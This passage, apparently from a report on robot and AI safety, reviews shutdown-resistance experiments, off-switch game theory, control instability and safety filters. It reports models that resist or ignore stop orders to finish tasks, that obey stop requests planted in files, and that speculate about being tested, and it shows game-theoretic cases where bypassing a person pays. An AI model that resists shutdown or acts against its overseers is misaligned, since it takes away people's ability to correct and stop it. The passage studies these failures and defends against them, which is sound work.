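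Two further results are evidence against a drive to survive. Gemini still complied 100 percent of the time when it was also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and when the shutdown order came after it had finished its task. The researchers describe the problem as "accident risk", meaning harm from unclear instructions that neither the user nor the model intended. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

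A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated the comparison on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The model resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with wording based on DeepMind's.

Palisade's researchers accept a good deal of this. They say they never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, and agree that much of it comes from something like a drive to complete the task. But they argue that ambiguity can't fully explain the resistance, because some models kept resisting after very explicit instructions. Ambiguity also doesn't explain, they say, why an instruction works less well in the system prompt. They admit that experiments like these are mostly existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in a certain way but reveal much less about when or why it does.

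Both sides agree that the models were trying to finish their tasks, but disagree about how worrying that is. One commenter under Google DeepMind's article argued that blocking a shutdown to finish a task is exactly the kind of reasoning people have worried about for decades. A sentence in the prompt can rule out one unwanted shortcut, but there will be others that nobody thought to mention. A reply distinguished this narrow reasoning about the current task from a general tendency towards self-preservation, for which the experiments provide no real evidence.

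A robot that keeps going when it should stop is dangerous even if it is only trying to finish its task. If a robot arm has pinned somebody against a wall, it has to stop, and it doesn't matter to that person whether the arm carries on to survive or to finish stacking boxes.

Thorstad questions whether these experiments show that a machine about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. The models Schlatter tested weren't doing anything harmful, and the evidence came from a single task. Most of the resistance under clear instructions came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. DeepMind had also shown that better wording could remove the resistance altogether.

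The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but not Grok 4. The complaint about a single task is also somewhat weaker now, since a study from October 2026 found low but persistent rates of resistance in newer models across three settings. The point about harm is a good one for catastrophic risks, but it is less reassuring for people who work next to heavy machines, which can do serious damage without any plan to do so.

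### Robots that moved when nobody had asked

Robots can also act on goals that no one has given them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, tested four commercial robots: two from Unitree, one from AgiBot and one from Booster. Each pairs a large language model with a smaller component that produces the movements. Over 133,400 executions, a search program tried inputs that did not ask for any movement. All four robots moved in response to some of them.

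The researchers classified 1,388 distinct failures and found two root causes by comparing the user's intent, the large model's interpretation of it, and the smaller component's actions.

The first root cause lies in the large model. In 70 cases it misinterpreted an ordinary remark as a request, and in 1,240 it interpreted the words correctly but added a goal that the user had never expressed. The second root cause, which accounts for the other 78 cases, lies in the handover between the two components. The large model interpreted the user correctly, but the smaller component treated part of the large model's text as a command.

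Added goals therefore accounted for 1,240 of the failures, or 89 percent. Of these, 576 came from a set-up the researchers had built themselves, with one of Google's Gemini models as the planner for the two Unitree robots. Without that set-up, the proportion is similar, at 664 out of 730, or 91 percent.

The totals don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the search program kept adjusting its inputs towards whatever produced movement, as an attacker might, and the study counts distinct failures rather than failures per hour of conversation. The totals also depended heavily on the robot's configuration. Booster's robot, with the same 19 movements available, produced no failures with one personality setting and 140 with another.

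In the 78 handover cases, the robots' movements result from a translation fault rather than rogue agency. Neither the user nor the large model had the movement as a goal, and a programmer could fix the problem by keeping text and commands apart. The 70 misreadings are more like a blindspot, because the robots lacked information about what the user really wanted.

The 1,240 added goals fit the definition of rogue agency best, at least when they arise by accident. If someone provokes them on purpose, the same weakness is an adversarial vulnerability. Even the accidental cases are a mild form, because the robots made single movements or short series of them, and the study doesn't show any robot working around an obstacle to reach the same goal. That behaviour is what made the shutdown experiments worrying.

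### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple game between a robot and a person to explain what would make a machine leave its off switch alone. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

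Suppose a household robot could throw out a stack of old papers. There is a 0.6 probability that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them away is worth +10 to the owner. There is a 0.4 probability that they matter, in which case the result is −20. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Throw the papers out: $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$.
- Switch itself off: 0.
- Defer to the owner, who knows whether the papers matter: $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = +6$.

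Deferring is the best option because the owner stops the robot only when stopping is better. More generally, let $U$ be the value of the action to the person, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows it. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0).$$

A person who always decides correctly allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. This removes all the bad outcomes from the first term, so $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible. Even if the robot were 95 percent sure that the papers were rubbish, deferring would be worth 9.5 and throwing them out only 8.5.

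The person's choice has to depend on the value of the action. A random power cut would give the robot no information about the papers, so a robot that expected its work to do good would have a reason to guard against power cuts. An owner reaching for the switch, by contrast, is evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad uses similar reasoning to argue that an urgent request to stop should make a machine more inclined to shut down.

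### When deference fails

People make mistakes, and this can reverse the result. Suppose the owner gets it wrong one time in five, whether or not the papers matter:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Value of deferring to a person who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

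The uncertain robot should still defer. The robot that is 95 percent sure does better by going ahead, and would defer only to a person who erred less than about 9.5 percent of the time. A robot that is completely certain never gains by deferring to someone fallible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same weakness, in which a robot has less reason to defer when it is more certain of what a person wants or considers that person more irrational.

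A robot should sometimes prevent people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But resisting shutdown is a problem when the robot's certainty about its goal is unjustified. A cleaning robot that treats its points as the true measure of value has no reason to let a person correct it. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't identify useful actions to propose.

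Deference can also fail when the person never makes a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a case in which each side knows something the other doesn't. A person wants to delete some files, and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant knows only whether its deletion code is the old kind or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

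| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has, and does best by saying yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The best policy for both of them therefore includes sometimes bypassing the person.

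Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, the seemingly obvious remedy, can sometimes make the assistant defer less. Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. Recommending deference is guaranteed to be safe only when the person has all the information the assistant has. A robot with lidar and a dozen cameras will often have information its owner lacks.

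Both versions of the game assume that the robot loses nothing by waiting for an answer, which is rarely true of moving machines. A car that has to brake for a child, for example, can't wait. With a 95 percent chance that the action is good, even a perfect judge adds only 1 point, so if the delay loses more than that, the robot does better to act at once. The original game also makes the person the robot's only source of information. If there are others, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

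More basically, the game assumes a machine that aims at its owner's good and has a well-founded estimate of its own uncertainty. A vision-language-action model that copies human demonstrations has no such estimate for designers to adjust. The result describes what an ideal machine would have reason to do, so engineers still need to test real machines.

### Tests before release

Developers can test whether a model obeys a stop order by interrupting it at many points in its work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) does this by inserting a stop request into a recording of an agent's task and logging what the model does next. The study ran 63,000 evaluations of seven recent models on software tasks. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

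Overall, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks, but it failed only 0.9 percent of the time on the programming tasks, so a low rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low one in another.

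On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most models that failed to stop carried on working without refusing or asking for more time, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed most of these failures. Some models treated a warning that they were about to exceed their budget as a reason to work faster. Some confirmed that the request to stop was genuine and still continued, often because they had work to finish.

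Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 percent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 percent. However, distrust can help a model resist fake stop requests. When the researchers planted such requests in files that the models read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. A model that stops readily for its operator may stop just as readily for anyone else if it cannot verify the request.

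These were software agents. The results of *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* suggest that developers should test a model on the robot it will control. Simulation can replace some of this testing. When models controlled the position of the robot's gripper, they refused 18 percent of harmful requests on the real robot and 19 percent in simulation. Simulation was less reliable when they controlled each joint directly, with models refusing 41 percent on the real robot and 31 percent in simulation.

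Testers also need to see the commands that a robot's software issues. In one test by Huang and colleagues, motion capture detected only 831 of the 1,783 actions the software ordered. Most of the rest were commands the robot could not carry out at the time, such as an order to walk while it was sitting down. An outside observer would have seen nothing wrong, but the same command might have worked a minute later.

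A model that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. In a fleet of 4,000 machines that each receive one stop order a day, that rate would mean 12 ignored orders a day. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In DeepMind's experiment, Gemini's output included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the episodes in which it failed to comply.

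### Narrow permissions and a switch out of reach

Since tests can't rule out every unwanted goal, developers can also limit the actions a machine can take to pursue one. A cleaning robot doesn't need to unlock doors or use the stove, so its software shouldn't offer those actions. A shorter list of actions won't necessarily make unrequested movements rarer. In Huang's study, AgiBot's robot had 56 available actions and produced one failure, while Booster's had only 19 and produced up to 140 failures. But the list does limit the worst that can happen, since developers can leave out actions like jumping, which is much more dangerous than waving when nobody has requested it.

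The component that enforces a limit also matters. Unitree's four-legged robot normally requires confirmation before it leaps forward. Huang and colleagues found that it could leap without confirmation, because the large model detected no dangerous request and so never started the confirmation process. A check in the component that drives the motors would have caught the leap, however the command arose. Safety filters extend this idea by checking each proposed action.

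The same reasoning applies to the off switch. Palisade's dog could interfere with its shutdown because the mechanism was within the model's reach. A switch that cuts power to the motors through its own circuit works without the model having to understand the order, check who gave it or agree with it. This also avoids the problem of fake stop requests. If losing power would make a machine fall over or drop something, the switch can first hand control to a simple, separate program that moves the machine to a safe position.

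Cutting the connection to a remote model may not stop a robot. Many commercial robots run their large model in a data centre, but the smaller component on board might continue with the last plan it received. Perez warns more generally that stopping an AI system at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and proposes a legal duty to maintain a means of stopping it at every point where a halt is possible.

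The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar that brings them to a safe state, but it does not specify what counts as safe or who may press the button. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, cases of physical harm usually lacked a technical means of stopping the system, while cases of economic and informational harm usually lacked the legal authority to stop it.

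A working switch helps only if someone presses it, and people may not do so even when the danger is in plain view. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The owner of the cleaning robot can't see the danger at all and has no reason to press the switch, because the robot's report shows only that every room is clean.

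## Operational instability in a single machine

A machine with the right goal can still be dangerous if its corrections push it further from that goal. The cleaning robot that hides dirt is different because it moves smoothly and precisely, and only its goal is wrong.

A machine is stable if it returns to its intended behaviour after a small disturbance. In the earlier lane-keeping example, corrections of half the measured error brought the car back to the middle, while corrections of 2.2 times the error sent it over the line. A correction of $c$ times the error leaves $1 - c$ times the original error, so repeated corrections shrink the error only if $c$ is between 0 and 2.

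Stability in this sense covers only small disturbances. A two-legged robot may recover from a nudge and still fall over after a shove. Engineers call a machine *open-loop stable* if disturbances die out without feedback, and *closed-loop stable* if they die out while a controller reacts to measurements. A hanging pendulum is open-loop stable, but a four-rotor drone is not, since it soon tips over if its rotors turn at fixed speeds. Feedback can stabilise the drone, but bad feedback can destabilise a machine that would have settled by itself.

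### How delay turns corrections into disturbances

Suppose a drone is hovering 1 metre from its target, and its controller moves it towards the target at a speed of $k$ times the measured distance, with $k = 2$ per second. If the measurements arrive instantly, the drone starts at 2 metres per second, slows as it gets closer, and never overshoots.

If the measurements are 1 second old, the drone flies left at 2 metres per second for a second, because the controller is still using measurements that show it 1 metre to the right of the target. It passes the target after half a second and ends that second 1 metre to the left. The controller, still acting on old measurements, keeps steering it left until it is 1.5 metres from the target. It then swings to 2.1 metres on the right and 2.9 metres on the left. With a delay of half a second, the drone swings to 0.5 metres on the left, then 0.24 metres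 on the right, and the swings keep shrinking towards zero.

Bertram, in *Delay-Differential Equations*, derives the exact limit. If $x$ is the distance from the target and $\tau$ is the delay, the drone obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau).$$

At the boundary between errors that die out and errors that grow, the drone swings with constant amplitude, so $x = \cos \omega t$ for some frequency $\omega$. Substituting this gives $\omega \sin \omega t = k \cos(\omega t - \omega\tau)$. The shortest delay at which the two sides match has $\omega\tau = \pi/2$ and $\omega = k$. Errors therefore die out only if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. With $k = 2$, the delay must be below 0.785 seconds, so the drone is stable with a delay of 0.5 seconds ($k\tau = 1$) but unstable with a delay of 1 second ($k\tau = 2$).

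At that limit, each correction arrives a quarter of a swing late, so the controller pushes hardest as the drone passes its target, when it should not be pushing at all.

The swings of a real machine do not grow forever, because its motors have a top speed. Bertram shows a similar effect in a model of population growth with delayed feedback, where the oscillation grows to a fixed size and stays there. A robot arm in this state is still unsafe to stand beside, even though it may look as if it has settled into a rhythm.

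Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, lists computation and communication among the many causes of delay, and a robot that relies on a large model in a distant data centre needs a lot of both. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's target can go out of date while the robot is still sensing and computing.

One remedy is to make weaker corrections. With $k = 1$, the drone can tolerate a delay of 1 second, but it takes longer to recover from a gust. Mirkin prefers dead-time compensation, in which the controller explicitly allows for the delay. For example, the controller can use its recent commands and a model of the drone to predict where the drone will be when the next command takes effect. It can then correct strongly despite the delay, as long as the model is accurate.

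### Copies of an expert drift

Many robots learn by *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. Errors can compound because the network's own actions determine which situations it meets next. For example, a small steering error takes a car slightly closer to the kerb than the human demonstrator ever drove. The network has no training examples from that position, so it is likely to make a larger error, which takes the car even further from the situations in the demonstrations.

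*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the error of a policy trained to imitate an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visited, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the total cost. Over $T$ steps, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

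The square comes from mistakes that the policy never recovers from. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the task takes 100 steps, a policy that recovered at once from every mistake would make 0.1 mistakes on average. If its first mistake led to unfamiliar situations where it got every later step wrong, it would make 4.9 on average. Over 200 steps, it would make 19, nearly four times as many.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The partly trained policy drives, and the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Developers add these labels to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat. The data then includes the policy's typical errors and the right responses to them.

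This changes the bound on the extra cost to $uT\varepsilon$ for a task of $T$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy errs in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that each mistake can add to the cost of finishing the task with the expert in charge. For a 100-step task with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 3$, the bound is 0.3.

The improvement depends on $u$ being small, meaning that an expert could recover quickly. Even an expert can't recover after a robot drops a glass, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that $u$ can grow with the length of the task. DAgger also requires someone to let an imperfect policy drive, which is fine in the video games they tested it on but risky on a street.

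### Exponential growth, even with a stable machine and a stable expert

The quadratic bound assumes that a policy usually chooses exactly the same action as the expert. This is reasonable for a choice between left and right, but a steering angle is continuous, and a network will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. Almost every step then counts as a mistake, which makes the bound useless for steering.

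Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of errors in imitation learning. Their assumptions appear favourable. The machine is stable both in open loop and under the expert's control, and both machine and expert respond smoothly and predictably. However, the learner receives only the expert's demonstrations and does not know exactly how the machine responds to commands. The learned policy must also be simple, meaning that it responds smoothly, uses only the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same kind in every state.

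They prove that on some problems of this kind, any such policy's error grows by at least 5 percent per step, up to a ceiling. At 5 percent per step, an error grows about 130-fold over 100 steps.

The core of the proof is a pair of machines that look identical in the demonstrations. In a version with specific numbers, each machine has a sideways error $x$ and a second quantity $y$, which could be how far it leans. The policy chooses a sideways action $u$ at each step:

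- Machine A: the next $x$ is $1.4x + 0.6y + u$.
- Machine B: the next $x$ is $-0.9x + 0.6y + u$.

Both machines are stable without control. In machine B, a sideways error flips from side to side and shrinks by 10 percent per step. In machine A, a sideways error changes the lean, and the lean pulls the machine back.

The expert starts these demonstrations with $x = 0$ and chooses $u = -0.6y$, which keeps $x$ at zero. A policy that copies the expert therefore cancels the effect of the lean, which had kept machine A stable. The policy must now correct sideways errors itself, but the demonstrations contain no such corrections. Suppose it adds a correction $ax$. On machine A, the next error is $(1.4 + a)x$, which shrinks only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4. On machine B, it is $(-0.9 + a)x$, which shrinks only if $a$ is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of $a$ works for both. The best compromise,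 $a = -0.25$, makes errors grow by 15 percent per step on either machine.

The expert for machine A uses $a = -1.4$ and the expert for machine B uses $a = 0.9$, and both remove a sideways error in one step. But the demonstrations contain no sideways errors, so the learner can't infer which value to use.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a problem built this way. During training, ordinary behaviour cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error on the running machine rose. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because they didn't disrupt the machine's own stability.

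The researchers built this example as a worst case. It shows that errors can grow exponentially even when the machine is stable, the expert is good and the copying is accurate, but it doesn't show that they do so in a typical robot.

Errors need not grow exponentially if any of several assumptions is dropped. A policy with memory can try a correction, check whether the error shrank, and infer which machine it is controlling. Policies that respond abruptly, or whose randomness depends on the state, can also avoid exponential growth. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent it even for simple policies. A slightly clumsy demonstrator may be a better teacher than a flawless one, because the recordings also cover errors and recoveries.

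If the machine is not open-loop stable, errors can double at every step in the worst case, and no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can prevent this.

### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot policies now use *action chunking*, which means predicting a short sequence of actions from one observation of the scene. The robot carries out several of these actions before observing again. In the experiments of Simchowitz and colleagues, this prevented errors from growing exponentially, even though acting without new observations might seem less safe.

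Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why carrying out several actions between observations can keep errors from growing. Suppose a policy triples any error each time it reacts to a new observation, while the machine's own dynamics reduce errors by 20 percent per step. If the policy reacts at every step, the error grows by a factor of $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ per step. If it carries out eight actions between observations, the error shrinks by a factor of $3 \times 0.8^8$, or about 0.5, over those eight steps. Predicting eight actions but carrying out only the first doesn't help, because the policy still reacts at every step.

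They prove that with long enough chunks, the error on the running machine stays within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task. The proof requires the machine to be open-loop stable. Robot arms often meet this condition because the policy only commands positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. A policy that set a drone's rotor speeds directly would have no such controller to stabilize the machine.

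For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's commands during some demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the machine slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's recoveries. In the example above, the noise would cause sideways errors, and the expert's responses would show whether the machine was A or B. Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection and doesn't require putting a half-trained policy in control.

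It is less clear whether real tasks meet the stability condition. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and hanging up a tool. Each test added a small error to one action, let the robot continue, and compared its path with an undisturbed run over the next 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the difference shrank fast enough to at least halve over those steps, and unstable if it grew fast enough to at least double.

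At most 5.5 percent of the states in any set of tests were stable, and between 3 and 31 percent were unstable. The rest showed no clear change. Giving the policy a new observation at every step often stopped an error from growing but rarely made it shrink.

Goyal tested only simulated robots, and a robot can still finish a task despite a small error that never shrinks. But the results cast doubt on the two usual reasons for expecting errors to disappear, that the machine absorbs them and that the policy corrects them. Goyal suggests explicitly training policies to recover from disturbances.

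Chunking also makes a robot slower to react. At ten actions per second, a robot that carries out eight actions between observations can go 0.8 seconds without detecting a hand in its path. The chunk length that best suppresses the policy's own errors may therefore be too long for working near people.

### Switching between modes

Most machines switch between several controllers, such as one for cruising and one for landing. Switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a drone has a sideways error and a tilt error, measured in comparable units. Its "hold position" mode removes any sideways error in one step, but tilts the drone by twice as much. Its "level out" mode removes any tilt, but leaves a sideways error twice as large.

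| Step | Hold position only | Alternating modes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | sideways 0.1 | sideways 0.1 |
| 1 | tilt 0.2 | tilt 0.2 |
| 2 | no error | sideways 0.4 |
| 3 | no error | tilt 0.8 |

A drone that stays in either "hold position" or "level out" mode clears both errors in two steps. If it switches modes at every step, the error doubles each time. Keeping it in each mode for at least two steps prevents this.

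Rapid switching often starts when a noisy measurement hovers around a threshold. If a robot slows down whenever it detects a person within 2 metres, and the person is standing almost exactly 2 metres away, it may repeatedly brake and accelerate. Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds, so that the robot slows down at 2 metres and speeds up again only at 2.5.

Switching controllers can also discard information that the next controller needs. If an arm is pressing on a door with 20 newtons and the new controller starts from zero, the arm will jerk. The new controller should start from the old one's last command.

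### Updates and the step from simulation to hardware

A software update can make a machine unstable even if it improves every component it changes. Suppose a company gives the drone a more accurate vision model that takes 0.3 seconds longer to run. This raises the delay from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and $k\tau$ from 1 to 1.6, just above the limit. The drone now oscillates, even though the controller's code hasn't changed and the vision model would pass any accuracy test.

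Developers therefore need to test an update on the complete loop, including its timing. Gao and colleagues say newly trained model weights must pass validation before release, and they treat release as separate from activating the new policy on a robot. An operator can then check that the update suits a particular machine before activating it, since that machine may have older motors or a slower computer than the one the developers used.

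Moving from simulation to hardware causes similar trouble. Suppose developers tune a robot's corrections in a simulator to 1.8 times the error, which multiplies the error by −0.8 at each step. If the real motors respond 20 percent more strongly than the simulated ones, the actual correction is 2.16 times the error, and the error grows by 16 percent per step. Friction, loose joints and battery charge can change a machine's response, and simulators often omit delays.

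A common remedy is to vary these properties during training, so that the policy practises on thousands of slightly different simulated robots. This helps only if the variation includes the real robot's properties. The example of machines A and B also suggests that a policy without memory may be unable to handle the whole range, because a correction that stabilises one robot can destabilise another. A policy that remembers how its robot has responded over the last few seconds can adapt to that robot.

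### Finding instability before it causes harm

The most direct test is to disturb the machine and measure whether the error shrinks. Testers can push a walking robot, shift an object during a grasp, or add a small error to a command, as Goyal did. When the policy made random choices, he kept them the same in the disturbed and undisturbed runs, so the disturbance was the only difference.

How unstable a machine appears depends on the length of the test. In a task where an arm lifts an object, Goyal classified 21 percent of the demonstrated states as unstable over 24 steps, but 70 percent over the first 8, because errors grew quickly at first and then levelled off. A short test can therefore exaggerate the long-term danger, while a long one can hide an early jump in error big enough to make the arm hit somebody.

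Accuracy on recorded demonstrations is a poor substitute for these tests, as the experiments of Simchowitz and colleagues showed.

A second check is the *delay margin*, the extra delay a machine can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The drone with $k = 2$ and a delay of 0.5 seconds has a margin of 0.285 seconds. When the equations are unknown, as they are for most learned policies, testers can measure the margin by adding artificial delay in small steps until the swings stop shrinking. The team can then reject an update that would use up the margin.

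Operators can detect a shrinking stability margin from logs of normal use. If each of the drone's swings is half the size of the one before, it is settling well. If that ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over several months, the drone still settles, but something is wearing out or slowing down.

The timing of the swings helps identify their cause. Near the limit, one full swing in the simple drone model takes about four times the delay, so a two-second swing suggests a delay of about half a second. Bertram describes similar reasoning in medicine. Some patients alternate between deep and shallow breaths in a cycle of about 1.2 minutes. Researchers can use a model to infer from this cycle that the brain's control of breathing lags 18 to 30 seconds behind the blood's carbon dioxide level.

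Instability may also be predictable from what a robot can sense. Goyal trained a network on camera images and joint positions to distinguish states in which errors grow from states in which they shrink. Given one of each, the network ranked them correctly between 63 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the task. This is too unreliable to be the only safeguard, but a robot could slow down when the network predicts that errors will grow.

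Staged trials limit the damage from any instability that these checks miss. A team might start in simulation, test the robot on a safety tether, run it slowly in an empty room, and only then let it work normally near people, with a simple backup controller ready to take over. A few machines should receive each update before the rest, although a small trial can't reveal instability that arises only when many machines interact.

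Steering that is stable at low speed may be unstable at high speed. If a car steers back towards the middle of its lane at an angle proportional to its error, doubling its speed doubles how fast it moves sideways, and so doubles $k$. With a delay of half a second, a car with $k = 2$ at 30 miles an hour has $k\tau = 1$ and settles. At 60 miles an hour, with the same software and delay, $k\tau$ is 2 and the car swings out of its lane.

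## Safety filters and backup controllers

A safety filter is a separate component that checks every command and changes or blocks the dangerous ones. It works the same way whether a bad command comes from a delay, a badly chosen reward, a gap in the training data or an attacker's instructions. The makers of the car that swings out of its lane at 60 miles an hour can therefore use one to limit the damage before they trace the problem to a timing fault.

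*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) argues that robots need "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone can't show that a dangerous failure is extremely rare. Engineers also need to understand how a component works inside, which they can't yet do for large neural networks, so the paper recommends that they instead trust something simpler that guards the network.

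### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that chooses between them. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to let engineers safely test new controllers and update software on machines where a mistake could be dangerous.

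Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, towards a stopped lorry. The advanced controller is a neural network. The backup simply brakes in a straight line, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. Ten times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. Predict the car's position and speed at the next check if the network's command goes ahead.
2. Calculate whether the backup could still stop the car short of the lorry from there.
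3. If it could, let the command through.
4. If it could not, switch to the backup now.

The backup can always stop the car in time because the previous check confirmed that it could. A monitor that waited for a visible emergency would switch too late.

At 20 metres per second, the backup needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop the car. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the car travels another 10 metres first. It also covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup while the lorry is at least 52 metres away. If the network is accelerating at 3 metres per second every second, and its command stays in effect until the brakes engage, that distance rises to 60 metres.

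A backup that runs a copy of the main network would probably fail in the same situations. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends a backup that uses a different kind of algorithm or sensor. The backup also has to keep running when the main software crashes. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BlueBox, which runs a formally verified safety controller on its own isolated hardware.

The monitor also needs a second, stricter threshold for returning control to the network, so that the car does not alternate between braking and accelerating.

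Simplex switches from one controller to the other all at once. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also covers filters that adjust the advanced controller's commands gradually. These filters need a measure of how close the machine is to danger.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Two mathematical tools let engineers prove something about a machine's future without calculating its whole path. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ shows that a machine will reach its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the machine is away from the target. For example, take the drone that flies towards its target at twice its distance $x$ per second, with no delay, and let $V = x^2$. Then

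$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x \times (-2x) = -4V,$$

which is negative unless the drone is already at the target. The drone therefore approaches the target from any starting point. If its measurements are a second old, this proof fails, because the drone flies past the target and $V$ starts to rise.

A *control barrier function* $h$ shows that a machine can stay out of danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. In every safe state, the machine must also have at least one available command that satisfies

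$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. This condition limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a margin of 20 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 metre per second. A machine that always obeys the condition can get closer and closer to the edge, but never crosses it.

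A car that never leaves its garage satisfies the barrier condition but doesn't reach its destination. A robot that must finish a job safely may therefore need both a barrier function and a Lyapunov function, and the two can conflict. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, use a Lyapunov function to keep a robot arm on its planned path, but let the arm leave that path whenever the barrier condition requires it.

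Engineers can also try to prove such properties for the neural network itself, which would reduce the need for a filter. This is difficult because a proof must cover every state in a region, rather than a single state as a test does. A drone's motion has 12 variables, describing its position, its tilt, and the rates at which both change. Dividing each into just ten intervals gives a trillion combinations, and a camera image has far more than 12 variables. Bloomfield and Rushby report that methods for guaranteeing a network's robustness to small changes in its input had scaled only to fairly simple systems, not to a self-driving car's object detector.

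### A barrier for braking

For the car approaching the lorry, let $d$ be the distance to the lorry, $v$ the car's speed and $a$ its strongest braking, 5 metres per second every second. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after a full stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The distance alone would not work as $h$. With $h = d$ and $\alpha = 1$, the condition would allow the car to travel at 20 metres per second when it was 20 metres from the lorry, though it needs 40 metres to stop from that speed.

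Let $u$ be the commanded acceleration, which is negative for braking. The distance shrinks at speed $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{vu}{a}.$$

Putting this into the barrier condition and rearranging gives a limit on the command:

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 metres per second, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit works out as follows:

| Distance to lorry | Margin $h$ | What the filter allows |
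|---|---|---|
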